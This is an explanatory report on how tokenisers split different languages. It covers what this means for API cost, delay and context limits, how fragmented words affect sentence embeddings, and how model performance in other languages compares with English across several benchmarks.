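Answers cost more per token than questions. Anthropic, for example, charges $2 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 5 and $10 per million output tokens. A premium measured on translations predicts the input bill much better than the output bill, because the number of tokens in an answer also depends on how much the model writes. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a reasoning test in 43 languages, Greek had the largest premium on the questions given to OpenAI's model, at 1.84, while Icelandic had the largest on the answers, at 1.51. *EfficientXLang* (2025) found that models such as DeepSeek R1 often reason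 in fewer tokens in other languages than in English.

Long conversations widen the cost gap between languages, because many programs resend the whole history with every message. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) simulated a conversation in which each turn adds the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens. It used the prices of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are $2 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. The conversation reaches the higher price at turn 41 in English, but at turn 29 in French, which needs 1.41 times as many tokens. Between those turns, each French message costs 2.8 times as much as its English equivalent.

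By the same arithmetic, a conversation in a language with a premium of 4.5 would reach the higher price at turn 9, and each message would then cost nine times as much as in English until turn 41. The conversation would overflow a 128,000-token window at turn 6, compared with turn 26 in English. Serval's simulation leaves out prompt caching, a discount that many providers give on repeated text, so real bills can be lower.

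### The audits of 2023

Two studies from 2023 first measured these costs across many languages. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) counted tokens in the FLORES-200 translations. ChatGPT and GPT-4 used the same tokeniser at the time.

| Language | GPT-2 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 3.21 | 1.91 | 0.97 |
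| Japanese | 3.00 | 2.30 | 1.11 |
| Arabic | 4.40 | 3.04 | 1.18 |
| Bulgarian | 5.51 | 2.64 | 1.16 |
| Shan | 18.76 | 15.05 | 4.43 |

Shan, a language of Myanmar, had the highest premium on GPT-4's tokeniser. One Shan word for "you", a consonant with three attached signs, takes up 12 bytes. GPT-4's tokeniser split it into nine tokens, while the English word is a single token. Dzongkha, Odia and Santali also had premiums above 12. The XLM-R column shows that much lower premiums were already possible for the larger languages, but XLM-R processes text without generating it, so it could not replace ChatGPT.

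Charging by the character would still leave prices unequal. Petrov and colleagues calculated that, for the same content, Burmese needs 1.24 times as many characters as English and Cantonese only 0.31 times as many, so Burmese users would pay four times as much as Cantonese users. A company could equalise prices by calculating bills with a separate, fairer tokeniser. But the model would still process the original tokens, so users of languages that need more of them would still fit less text in the context window and wait longer for answers.

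Ahia and colleagues estimated that most of the Indian languages they examined cost close to five times as much as English on ChatGPT. Worked examples in the prompt usually improved ChatGPT's answers, but at the time it could handle only 4,096 tokens, including its answer. For most of the news articles in Telugu and Amharic, not even one example fitted beside the article to be summarised. Ahia and colleagues suspected that examples would have helped in these languages too, but could not test this. BLOOMZ, the other model in their study, did no better with examples in any language, so lost context does not always make answers worse.

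Many speakers of the languages that cost more to use live in places where people can less easily afford the service. Extra tokens also take up more of the context window, but windows have since grown large enough that this is no longer a problem for short articles. Claude Sonnet 5 accepts a million tokens. In a language that needs 4.5 times as many tokens as English, that holds as much content as about 222,000 tokens of English.

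### What newer tokenisers changed

Serval measured premiums in 2026 on 1,997 sentences from English news and their professional translations. OpenAI now uses o200k for the GPT-5 family too.

| Language | o200k | Gemma 3 | Tekken | Llama 3 | DeepSeek | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.31 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
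| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.30 | 1.73 | 1.70 | 1.66 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 1.84 | 2.63 | 2.90 | 4.56 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 14.32 | 8.50 | 6.46 | 6.27 |

The premium fell from 3.04 with GPT-4's tokeniser to 1.43 with o200k for Arabic, and from 1.91 to 1.26 for Chinese. The two measurements used different sentences, but that could hardly explain such large drops. The French premium fell much less, from 1.60 to 1.36, because it was lower to begin with.

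The improvement is uneven. The same text takes fewer tokens in Hindi than in French on Gemma 3, but almost three times as many on Qwen3, whose splitting rule cuts Hindi words at their vowel signs. Tekken has the lowest premium in the table for Arabic and by far the highest for Khmer. A user who writes in Khmer could therefore need almost six times as many tokens, relative to English, with one current tokeniser as with another.

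Many African languages are still expensive. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, compared the number of tokens per word in 20 of them with the number in English. On GPT-5's tokeniser the median ratio was 1.88, but Amharic reached 7.4 and Bambara in the N'Ko script reached 8.92, so a context window holds about 11% as many words of Bambara in N'Ko as of English. Google's Gemma 4 had the lowest average ratio, 2.38, compared with 3.31 for GPT-4's tokeniser. Amharic often expresses in one word what English says in several, so a ratio based on words rather than sentences probably overstates the extra cost of a text translated into Amharic.

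The same problem explains an extreme figure for Japanese. Chiu (2026) tested 24 tokenisers and reported that GPT-2 used 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English, while newer tokenisers used less than four times as many. When Petrov and colleagues compared the same sentences in both languages, GPT-2 used only 3.00 times as many tokens for Japanese. Most of the 56-fold difference must therefore come from how Chiu counted words in a language without spaces.

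### Why the script alone does not decide the premium

For their Tokenization Equity Audit, Roy and colleagues took 120 short English texts that help beginners with Python, from error messages to explanations with code, and had them translated into five languages.

| Language | Script | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 1.44 | 1.70 | 3.86 |
| Bengali | Bengali | 1.56 | 4.50 | 4.44 |
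| Hindi | Devanagari | 1.72 | 4.86 | 5.20 |
| Tamil | Tamil | 2.09 | 6.55 | 6.57 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 2.37 | 3.18 | 3.33 |

Yoruba has the highest premium on GPT-4o's tokeniser, 2.37, although it uses the Latin alphabet. It adds dots below some letters and accents for tone, and Roy and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary has too few entries for these. Some combinations have no single Unicode character, so ẹ́, for example, is written as a letter plus a combining mark and takes five bytes. The Yoruba figure is rough because the text was machine-translated, and only the Bengali and Hindi translations were fully checked by speakers. But Serval, using professional translations, also found a higher premium on this tokeniser for a Latin-script language, Tahitian (2.08), than for Hindi (1.61).

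The Latin alphabet does seem to keep the premium down. On the other two tokenisers, Yoruba has a lower premium than any of the three Indian languages. Its premium varies between 2.37 and 3.33, while Bengali's nearly triples from the best tokeniser to the worst. Even a vocabulary with hardly any Yoruba contains the basic Latin letters and many short combinations of them, and some vocabularies have less than that for Bengali.

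Roy and colleagues attribute the difference between GPT-4o and the other two to commercial companies investing more in multilingual vocabularies than developers of open models do. Serval's figures don't support this. Gemma 3 is an open model and has the lowest premium for Hindi, and OpenAI's open models use o200k.

The Bengali premium would also be higher in ordinary prose than in these texts, because the translators kept Python's error names in English, as Bengali programmers do. In the 62 texts that were at least three-quarters Bengali script, the premium averaged 2.11 for short phrases and 1.79 for longer texts.

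The price differences are tiny for texts this short. At GPT-4o's price, a thousand requests cost 7 cents more in Bengali than in English, and 18 cents more in Yoruba. The extra cost matters to someone who sends long documents or runs a service with many users.

Comparing scripts can also hide how much English differs from other languages written in the Latin alphabet. *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias* (Teklehaymanot and Nejdl, 2025) averages the FLORES-200 token counts for each script.

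| Script | Tokens per sentence |
|---|---|
| Myanmar | 357.2 |
| Ol Chiki (Santali) | 342.1 |
| Odia | 334.0 |
| Chinese, simplified | 56.8 |
| Chinese, traditional | 56.1 |
| Latin | 50.2 |

Petrov and colleagues had found that Odia needs 12.48 times as many tokens as English on the same tokeniser, which implies about 27 tokens for an English sentence. The average Latin-script language therefore needs nearly twice as many tokens as English, and Chinese needs only slightly more than that average. All these figures are for GPT-4's tokeniser. OpenAI had already replaced it in newer models when the comparison appeared, so the figures overstate the differences for users of those models.

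### A tokeniser that made English more expensive

A language's premium over English can also fall because English text needs more tokens than before. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, has a new tokeniser that could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same text. The price per token stayed the same. *Token counting*, a page of Anthropic's documentation, puts the increase at roughly 30% and lists later models with the same tokeniser, including Claude Fable 5.2. It says the exact increase depends on the content but gives no figures by language.

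*opus 4.7* (2026), a blog post from outside Anthropic, compared 53 languages and found that English prose needed 31% more tokens than before, while Hindi, Arabic, Hebrew, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean showed no change. No language needed fewer tokens. The post suggests that Anthropic removed long English tokens from the vocabulary, which would fit this pattern, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

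In *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, Willison (2026) counted the tokens in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has the old tokeniser, and Sonnet 5, which has the new one. Anthropic charges $3 per million input tokens for Sonnet 4.6 and $2 for Sonnet 5. The last two columns show the cost of sending a thousand copies of the text at those prices.

| Language | Tokens, old | Tokens, new | Premium, old | Premium, new | Cost, old | Cost, new |
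|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,356 | 3,341 | 1.00 | 1.00 | $7.07 | $6.68 |
| Spanish | 3,572 | 4,747 | 1.52 | 1.42 | $10.72 | $9.49 |
| Chinese | 3,334 | 3,360 | 1.42 | 1.01 | $10.00 | $6.72 |

The premium for Chinese has almost disappeared, but a Chinese text still takes as many tokens as before and fills as much of the context window. Chinese users pay a third less only because Anthropic cut the price per token. If Anthropic had made the same cut but kept the old tokeniser, the Chinese text would still cost 1.42 times as much as the English one, because a lower price per token reduces everyone's bill by the same percentage and doesn't change the ratio between languages.

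Prices per token are also hard to compare between companies. The English half of Serval's news sentences takes about 84,000 tokens with Claude's new tokeniser and between 52,000 and 54,000 with the others. At the same price per token, Claude would cost over 50% more for the same English text.

### Waiting for the answer

A model processes the tokens of a prompt together but writes its answer one token at a time, so extra tokens in the answer cause most of the delay. At 50 tokens per second, an answer that takes 300 tokens in English arrives in 6 seconds. The same content takes about 9 seconds in a language that needs 1.56 times as many tokens, and 27 seconds in one that needs 4.5 times as many.

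Reading time depends less on length, at least for short texts. Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, an older English model that reads text but does not generate it, on the FLORES-200 sentences. Processing time rose roughly linearly with the number of tokens, but the Shan sentences took less than twice as long as the English ones despite needing almost 19 times as many tokens. Evidently, much of the time went on work that does not depend on length.

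In a large current model, reading time is more nearly proportional to the token count. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) timed models reading FLORES text with Gemma 3's tokeniser and with small tokenisers each made for one language. In a 30-billion-parameter model, Gemma's tokeniser produced 1.61 times as many tokens for Telugu as the Telugu tokeniser did, and reading took 1.73 times as long. Both ratios compare two tokenisers on Telugu, so they don't measure how much slower Telugu is than English.

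Some estimates of computing cost are much higher. *The Token Tax* (2025) assumes that training cost rises with the square of fertility, the number of tokens per word, so doubling fertility would raise the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B from $105 million to $420 million. Computation in attention, the part of the network that compares tokens with one another, can grow with the square of the text's length, but the rest of the network does a fixed amount of computation per token. In the Nepali experiment by Regmi and colleagues, total computation rose only in proportion to the number of tokens.

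Token counts are only a rough guide to delay. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that time and energy use also depend on hardware, software and how many requests a server handles at once, and leaves direct measurement of both to future work. Somide calculates from token counts alone that the delay for N'Ko is almost nine times that for English, so a user's actual wait could be quite different.

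## Sentence embeddings built from fragmented words

A search engine that matches meaning instead of exact words computes a sentence embedding, a single vector, for each document in advance. It then computes one for the user's query and returns the documents whose vectors are closest. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Other programs group neighbouring vectors (clustering) or train a small classifier to label each vector, for example as "complaint" or "praise".

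A multilingual embedding model should place a Thai sentence close to its English translation, even though the two share no characters and the tokeniser may have cut the Thai words into pieces.

### From token vectors to a sentence vector

The standard way to turn a text's token vectors into one vector is mean pooling, or averaging. For a text of *n* tokens with output vectors x₁ to xₙ, the embedding is

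μ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

BERT models also place a marker at the start of every text, and some embedding models use only the marker's output vector, which is trained to summarise the sentence. Embedding models built from text-generating models often use the last token's vector instead, because those models process tokens in order and only the last position can draw on the whole text.

*Mexa* (2024) measures how closely a model's vectors for parallel sentences agree across languages, and uses that agreement to predict the model's scores on ordinary tests. In models trained mainly on English, it compares sentence vectors taken from the last token with weighted averages of all the tokens' vectors. The weighted average worked better, and the predictions had an average correlation of 0.90 with the actual scores across nine models.

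### When one word makes up 60% of the average

In the five-word Greek sentence Ο κατηγορούμενος ήταν στο δικαστήριο ("The accused was in court"), multilingual BERT cuts the word for "accused" into six pieces. If the other four words are one token each, "accused" supplies six of the ten vectors averaged into the sentence embedding. Its share is then 60%, instead of the 20% it would have if every word counted equally, and each other word's share falls from 20% to 10%.

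A simplified example shows how this affects similarity. Suppose every word has a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and the six pieces of "accused" all have the same vector. The example compares the sentence with a version that differs by one word. The replacement words, "hospital" and "judge", are one token each.

| Word changed | Cosine similarity, averaging words | Cosine similarity, averaging tokens |
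|---|---|---|
| "court" becomes "hospital" | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| "accused" becomes "judge" | 0.80 | 0.28 |

The sentences in each pair share four of their five words, so averaging whole-word vectors gives both pairs a similarity of 0.80. Averaging token vectors gives the sentences about the accused in court and the accused in hospital nearly the same embedding, but finds little similarity between the sentences about the accused and the judge in the same court.

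The distortion comes from uneven cutting. If a tokeniser cut all five words into three pieces each, every word would keep its 20% share, so a high tokenisation premium does not by itself unbalance the average. In Hindi, GPT-2's splitting rule cuts हिन्दी ("Hindi") into six pieces and है ("is") into two, so the noun gets three times the weight of the verb if BPE merges the bytes of each piece into one token. The extra weight may even help, since long words tend to be rarer and more informative than short ones, and search programs are often designed to give rare words more weight.

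### Can the encoder even out the weights?

The calculation above treats token vectors as fixed, but a BERT-style encoder recomputes them in every layer, using the rest of the sentence. By the last layer, the six vectors for "accused" also contain information about the court. Developers usually fine-tune the model with contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. If the model uses mean pooling, this training acts directly on the average of the token vectors, so the network can learn to compensate for pieces that would otherwise dominate the average.

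Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how much averaging loses in practice. Suppose one text has two tokens with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and another has two tokens that both have the vector (1, 0). Both texts average to (1, 0), so their embeddings are identical even though their tokens differ. Averaging is harmful in cases like this, where two texts have similar averages but differ in how their token vectors spread around them. The measure that Hara and colleagues propose is

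collapse = (1 − d_μ) × d_Σ

Here d_μ is the distance between the two averages and d_Σ is the distance between the two spreads, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The example has d_μ = 0 and d_Σ = 0.25, so its collapse is 0.25.

Across 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, this collapse averaged 0.396 for the original BERT, but 0.029 for E5-base and 0.018 for GTE-base, two embedding models fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning reduced the collapse in seven of the eight models tested. The exception was all-MiniLM-L12-v2, where it rose from 0.242 to 0.313. Models with less collapse also tended to do better on practical tasks.

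The robust models place the token vectors of a text close together, so the average depends less on how much weight each word has. If all ten vectors in the Greek sentence were identical, the weights would not affect the average at all. Real vectors are only similar, so the weights still have some effect. The experiment shows that an encoder can reduce this effect, but it tested English models with their tokenisers unchanged, so it does not show that any encoder does so for heavily fragmented Greek or Hindi.

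### Poorly trained pieces

A fragment may also start with a poor vector, either because it has no particular meaning, like the byte CE that begins most Greek letters, or because it is rare and training has barely improved its vector. Here too, later layers can build a better vector from the neighbouring pieces.

Multilingual models may handle the surface form of text in their early layers and something closer to its content in later ones. *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks*, by de Seyssel, Chi and colleagues, tested how well the vectors inside XLM-R distinguish languages and meanings. Differences between languages showed up mainly in the lower layers, while differences in meaning became stable in the deeper ones. This is indirect evidence about fragmented words, because the tests did not compare words by how many pieces they had.

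Latin offers a more direct test of individual words. Like Greek, it puts much of its grammar in word endings, and a tokeniser often separates the ending from the stem. *LAMB* (McCarthy, 2026), which introduces a new encoder for Latin, represented each word by its first piece, its last piece or a learned weighted average of all its pieces, and used that vector to label the word's part of speech. The choice had no detectable overall effect on accuracy across 15 models. If the first piece's vector had held only what was in that piece, it should have done clearly worse, because that piece often lacks the ending. The encoder had evidently passed information about the ending to the first piece's vector. However, training for the task adjusted the whole network, which could have taught the encoder to put the information in whichever vector the classifier used.

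The choice can matter more on other tasks. McCarthy cites an earlier study of Latin models by Hudspeth and colleagues (2025), which identified grammatical features such as case and tense in unfamiliar kinds of text. Accuracy was 80.2% using the last piece, 79.4% using the first and 77.6% using a plain average, so averaging lost some grammatical information that the last piece held. For finding names, the scores were 38.4 with the last piece, 37.0 with the average and 35.5 with the first. Losing a case ending may not matter much for a sentence embedding if the vector still represents who did what to whom.

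### Longer sequences

More pieces also mean a longer sequence, and researchers have found that embeddings of long texts tend to resemble one another. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that the main cause is changing content within the text, and that length alone does much less. They start with a proof about averaging. Take *k* vectors of length 1 and let C_pair be their average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) from one another. Let C_mean be their average cosine distance from their own mean. Then

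C_mean = 1 − √(1 − C_pair × (k − 1)/k)

The proof starts with the squared length of the mean vector, which is the average of all the dot products between the *k* vectors, including each vector's dot product with itself. This average is 1 − C_pair × (k − 1)/k. The average similarity between the vectors and their mean is the length of the mean vector, so taking the square root and subtracting it from 1 gives the result.

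The formula makes it possible to compare the effects of length and diversity.

| Number of vectors | Average distance from one another | Average distance from their mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.094 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 0.102 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.322 |

Tripling the number of vectors hardly changes how well their mean represents them, but tripling the distance between them makes the mean more than three times worse at representing them. Gao and colleagues apply the formula to sentences within a document, but the algebra holds for any vectors of length 1, including token vectors. Cutting a word into more pieces lengthens the text without adding a new topic, so the extra length alone should do little harm, provided the encoder gives the pieces similar vectors.

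Real embedding models don't simply average sentence vectors, so Gao and colleagues checked the relation on scientific papers. They joined ten sentences into one text and embedded it with the model bge-large. The sentences were neighbouring, some distance apart, or drawn at random from the whole collection. The more the ten sentences differed, the further their vectors lay from the vector of the joined text, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

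For longer documents, they define "semantic shift" as the sum of the distances between consecutive sentences multiplied by the average distance between all pairs of sentences. In their experiments, semantic shift was a better predictor than length of how tightly the embeddings of different texts crowded together. The measure still partly depends on length, because the sum grows with every sentence added. They also show that crowding does not necessarily make embeddings worse. The average distance between sentences settles near 0.2 in e5-large, 0.6 in bge-large and 0.8 in all-mpnet, yet the three models perform about equally well in practice.

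### Text that never reaches the model

Embedding models accept a limited number of tokens and usually drop the rest, so the dropped text has no effect on the embedding. The multilingual E5 models, for example, read at most 512 tokens and use XLM-R's tokeniser. This tokeniser produces 1.11 times as many tokens for Japanese as for the same content in English, so 512 Japanese tokens hold as much content as about 460 English tokens. For Shan, the ratio is 4.43, and 512 tokens hold as much as about 116 English tokens.

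A developer can avoid the loss by splitting documents into passages and embedding each one separately. A document of 2,000 English tokens needs four passages of up to 512 tokens, and its Shan translation needs eighteen. The search engine must store and compare more than four times as many vectors for the Shan version, and each covers less of the document. The limit makes no difference for short texts in any language.

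### Static embeddings

Older methods such as Word2Vec and GloVe give each unit one fixed vector, regardless of context. When a developer averages fixed vectors for subword tokens, the six pieces of "accused" keep their 60% share, and no later layer can adjust them. Training can partly compensate by giving uninformative pieces shorter vectors, which count for less in the average. But a piece such as the byte CE occurs in thousands of words and has the same vector in all of them.

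Averaging fixed vectors also loses the order of the pieces. The Japanese characters 書 ("write") and 減 ("decrease") consist of the same three bytes in different orders, E6 9B B8 and E6 B8 9B. If a tokeniser splits both into single bytes, averaging gives them the same vector. A BERT-style encoder also receives the position of each token, so it can tell the two characters apart.

### Minimal pairs in more than 275 languages

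These arguments suggest that a good encoder could cope with much of the fragmentation, but tests on real languages are needed to find out whether current encoders do. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) built the broadest such test, which covers more than 275 languages.

Each test item consists of an English sentence, its translation into another language, and a copy of the English sentence with one element of meaning changed. In one example, the original sentence is "The doctor believes the treatment works", the altered one is "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works", and the translation is in Sursilvan, a variety of the Swiss language Romansh. A model passes if it places the translation closer to the original English sentence than to the altered one. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

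A program makes the changes by converting the English sentence into a graph of its meaning, editing the graph and generating a new sentence from it. It can negate a verb, swap who did something with who it was done to, or replace a word with its opposite or a broader term, such as "bird" for "penguin". A second model filters out altered sentences that still mean nearly the same as the original. Michail and colleagues inspected 200 pairs from each of their three datasets and judged at least 99% of them valid, although some of the altered sentences are odd, such as one in which the team forces "the dark matter of the galaxy to darken".

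The datasets are FLORES-200 (about 200 languages), WMT24++ (61) and BOUQuET (275). The last two also include paragraphs. Each dataset uses the same English sentences for every language, so differences in accuracy between languages come from the translations and how the model represents them. The table gives average accuracy over all languages and all four kinds of change.

| Model | FLORES-200 | WMT24++ | BOUQuET |
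|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5-large-instruct | 0.905 | 0.899 | 0.842 |
| LaBSE | 0.896 | 0.917 | 0.823 |
| Multilingual E5-large | 0.890 | 0.883 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.842 | 0.839 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.680 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.696 | 0.735 | 0.644 |

LaBSE, a 471-million-parameter model built to find translations, beats an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model. The Qwen3 embedding models use the tokeniser of the text-generating models they come from, which splits Hindi, Thai and Khmer into much smaller pieces than XLM-R's does. They also differ from the other models in architecture and training, so the ranking doesn't show how much the tokeniser matters. Even the two E5-large models, which share a tokeniser, differ by 0.052 on BOUQuET.

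Accuracy falls as texts get longer. In BOUQuET, it is 16.0% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences. An altered paragraph differs from the original in only one sentence, so the change is a smaller part of the text. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' argument, since a longer paragraph adds content as well as tokens.

### Token counts and training text

Michail and colleagues then compared each language's accuracy, averaged over the models, with the median number of tokens that XLM-R's tokeniser produces for its texts, and with the amount of text it has in CC-100, the web collection used to train XLM-R. Figures are published for both training stages of one model, GTE-multilingual-base, so they could also compare its pretraining text with the paired texts used for contrastive fine-tuning. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy.

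| | FLORES-200 | WMT24++ | BOUQuET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | −0.786 | −0.516 | −0.708 |
| Amount of text in CC-100 | 0.766 | – | 0.733 |
| GTE only, pretraining text | 0.554 | 0.340 | 0.548 |
| GTE only, fine-tuning pairs | 0.681 | 0.638 | 0.619 |

Languages with more tokens per text tend to do worse. But XLM-R's vocabulary came from the same kind of web text as its training data, so a language with little text gets both few vocabulary entries and a poorly trained model. Accuracy would therefore fall as token counts rose even if fragmentation did no harm.

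How much of the correlation between tokens and accuracy would remain after controlling for the amount of text depends on how closely the number of tokens and the amount of text are correlated with each other. If the two FLORES-200 correlations with accuracy, −0.786 for tokens and 0.766 for text, covered the same languages, a correlation of −0.5 between tokens and text would leave −0.72 between tokens and accuracy. A correlation of −0.9 would leave −0.34. Even the remaining correlation might not be an effect of fragmentation, because CC-100 measures the models' training text only roughly, and the remaining correlation would include whatever it misses.

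The token count is also an imperfect measure. Michail and colleagues counted tokens with XLM-R's tokeniser, but six of the 14 encoder models use a different one. They treat the count as an indicator of how well models cover a language, and note that it may also reflect grammar or script. The fine-tuning figures point more towards training than tokenisation. In GTE, accuracy is more closely related to the number of fine-tuning pairs than to the amount of pretraining text, and developers collect those pairs long after they have fixed the vocabulary.

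The correlation is weakest in WMT24++, which contains mostly languages with a fair amount of text. FLORES-200 and BOUQuET include many languages that models hardly support, and a wider range of languages usually produces a stronger correlation. The −0.786 correlation is therefore a poor guide to how much a model would improve with fewer tokens in Greek or Japanese, which XLM-R's tokeniser already handles fairly well.

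The most fragmented languages in WMT24++ are the six written varieties of Romansh, which use the Latin alphabet and together have about 60,000 speakers. Models usually score 10 to 20% lower on them than on their average language. Michail and colleagues report a correlation of −0.986 between tokens and accuracy across the six, but the median token counts they list beside the scores give only about −0.70. Puter and the standardised variety, Rumantsch Grischun, both have a median of 58 tokens, but Rumantsch Grischun has the highest scores and Puter ranks fourth. Accuracy also falls roughly in line with the number of speakers, so the effects of fragmentation and scarcity are hard to separate even among closely related varieties.

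### Thai and its neighbours

Minimal pairs test only one skill. *MMTEB* (2025), a large community-built benchmark, covers many practical uses of embeddings in many languages, but only 22 of its 270 datasets are in Southeast Asian languages, according to *SEA-BED* (Ponwitayarat, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues, 2025). *SEA-BED* contains 169 datasets for ten languages, including Thai. Native speakers wrote the text in 120 of them, and the rest are translations.

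The table gives the average scores of six of the 17 models. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, and the other four languages have their own abugidas.

| Model | Indonesian | Thai | Burmese | Khmer | Lao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5-large-instruct | 79.5 | 81.1 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 79.7 | 81.5 | 74.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 |
| LaBSE | 74.0 | 70.2 | 73.6 | 74.1 | 79.8 |
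| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 75.6 | 75.9 | 49.1 | 44.1 | 29.8 |
| E5-mistral-7b-instruct | 79.2 | 74.8 | 48.9 | 56.5 | 28.0 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 78.3 | 55.2 | 32.8 | 30.2 | 24.0 |

Each language has its own mixture of datasets and tasks (70 for Indonesian, 55 for Thai and 19 for Lao), so a model's scores in different languages are only roughly comparable. Comparing two models in the same language is fairer because the tests are the same.

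Seven of the 17 models score higher in Thai than in Indonesian, including the two with the best averages across all ten languages. The averages over all 17 models are 70.6 for Thai, 72.2 for Vietnamese and 74.2 for Indonesian, but a few weak models account for much of the difference. The scores also vary by task. Thai averages 68.7 on judging how similar two sentences are, compared with 61.0 for Indonesian, but 67.7 on retrieving documents, compared with 72.7 for Indonesian. Both languages score low on clustering, with 38.5 for Thai and 43.6 for Indonesian.

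OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small scores between 65.1 and 78.3 in the five languages written in the Latin alphabet and between 24.0 and 55.2 in the other five, as would be expected if fragmentation harms embeddings. It uses GPT-4's tokeniser, which needs about four times as many tokens for Thai as for English. A shortage of training text would explain the scores almost as well. The score of 65.1 for Tetum, a Latin-script language of East Timor with very little text online, is only weak evidence against that explanation, because it comes from just four datasets and models average 99.8 on the Tetum classification task.

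Uneven weighting in an average cannot explain every such gap. E5-mistral-7b-instruct uses the last token's vector instead of averaging, and it still scores 28.0 in Lao. Ponwitayarat and colleagues attribute the failures of such models in Burmese, Khmer and Lao to smaller, lower-quality training data.

The two Qwen3 models provide the best evidence on whether an encoder can compensate for fragmented words. They share a tokeniser, so they receive the same tokens. The smaller model scores 45.8 points lower in Lao than in Indonesian, and the larger one only 1.5 points lower. In Khmer, the gap shrinks from 31.5 points to 4.3, although the tokeniser needs more than six times as many tokens for Khmer as for English. A larger model can therefore produce good sentence embeddings from severely fragmented words, at least when it has enough training.

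Fragmentation may still partly explain why the smaller model does so badly. If rebuilding words from fragments takes up some of a network's capacity, a network with 0.6 billion parameters has less to spare than one with 8 billion. Multilingual E5-large-instruct, which has about as many parameters as the small Qwen3 model, scores 78.1 in Khmer and 83.9 in Lao. Its tokeniser is better suited to those scripts, but its training also differed.

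Ponwitayarat and colleagues report that adding tokens to a model's vocabulary does not help every language and has the most effect in languages with non-Latin scripts. They consider it faster and cheaper to collect more training data, partly by machine translation from English, and recommend that developers do this first. In their tests, translating by machine instead of by hand made only a marginal difference.

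## How large the performance gap is in current models

How much worse a model does in other languages than in English depends on the task. On multiple-choice exams, the strongest models average above 90% across many languages, which leaves little room for a gap. When models released around the same time act as assistants that search emails and change calendars, their task completion rates are 9 to 18 percentage points lower in other languages than in English.

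### What each kind of test can miss

Most comparisons between languages use translated exams. Global MMLU, MMMLU and MMLU-ProX are all based on MMLU, an American collection of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to chemistry. Every language gets the same questions, so a lower score in Thai should reflect the language unless translation has changed a question's meaning or difficulty. The content also stays American. A law exam translated into Greek tests whether a model can answer questions about American law in Greek, which is of limited use to someone with a question about Greek law. Zhang, Konomi and colleagues (2026) give these faults as their reason for collecting questions from real Greek exams in *GreekMMLU*.

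INCLUDE, which has regional questions from many countries, and MILU, which has exam questions from India, also avoid translation from English. However, local exams differ from one another. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) point out in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that INCLUDE may test German on driving rules and French on something else, so a gap in scores between two languages may be due to the difference in subject.

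Multiple-choice exams test recognition, so a model can pick the right option in Thai without being able to write a good Thai sentence. Free-generation tests require the model to write the text itself, but researchers usually have another language model grade it, and that model may have the same weaknesses. Short factual answers are easier to grade. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test knowledge of India in 20 languages.

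An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by searching a calendar and sending an email. *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in English and ten other languages. These tasks are closer to practical use than an exam, but an agent can fail because it misunderstood the request, the translated calendar contains a mistake, or the grader rejected a good answer.

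The table shows scores from three tests, including the dialogue games of Hakimov and colleagues. A dash means that a language has no score in this comparison. The tests differ in difficulty and scoring, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Test and model | English | Spanish | Indonesian | Greek | Hindi | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 79.4 | 76.0 | – | 72.6 | 69.5 |
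| Facts about India, Gemma 4 31B | 62.2 | – | – | – | 66.9 | – |
| Facts about India, Sarvam 30B | 48.7 | – | – | – | 38.6 | – |
| Dialogue games, GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | – | – | 91.4 | – | – |
| Dialogue games, average of nine models | 61.9 | – | – | 56.4 | – | – |

Thai has no column because none of these tests gives it a separate score.

### Averages near the ceiling

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document published with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives average scores of 93.2% on Global MMLU, 92.9% on MILU and 90.5% on INCLUDE, according to a reader's summary in the Hacker News thread *System Card*.

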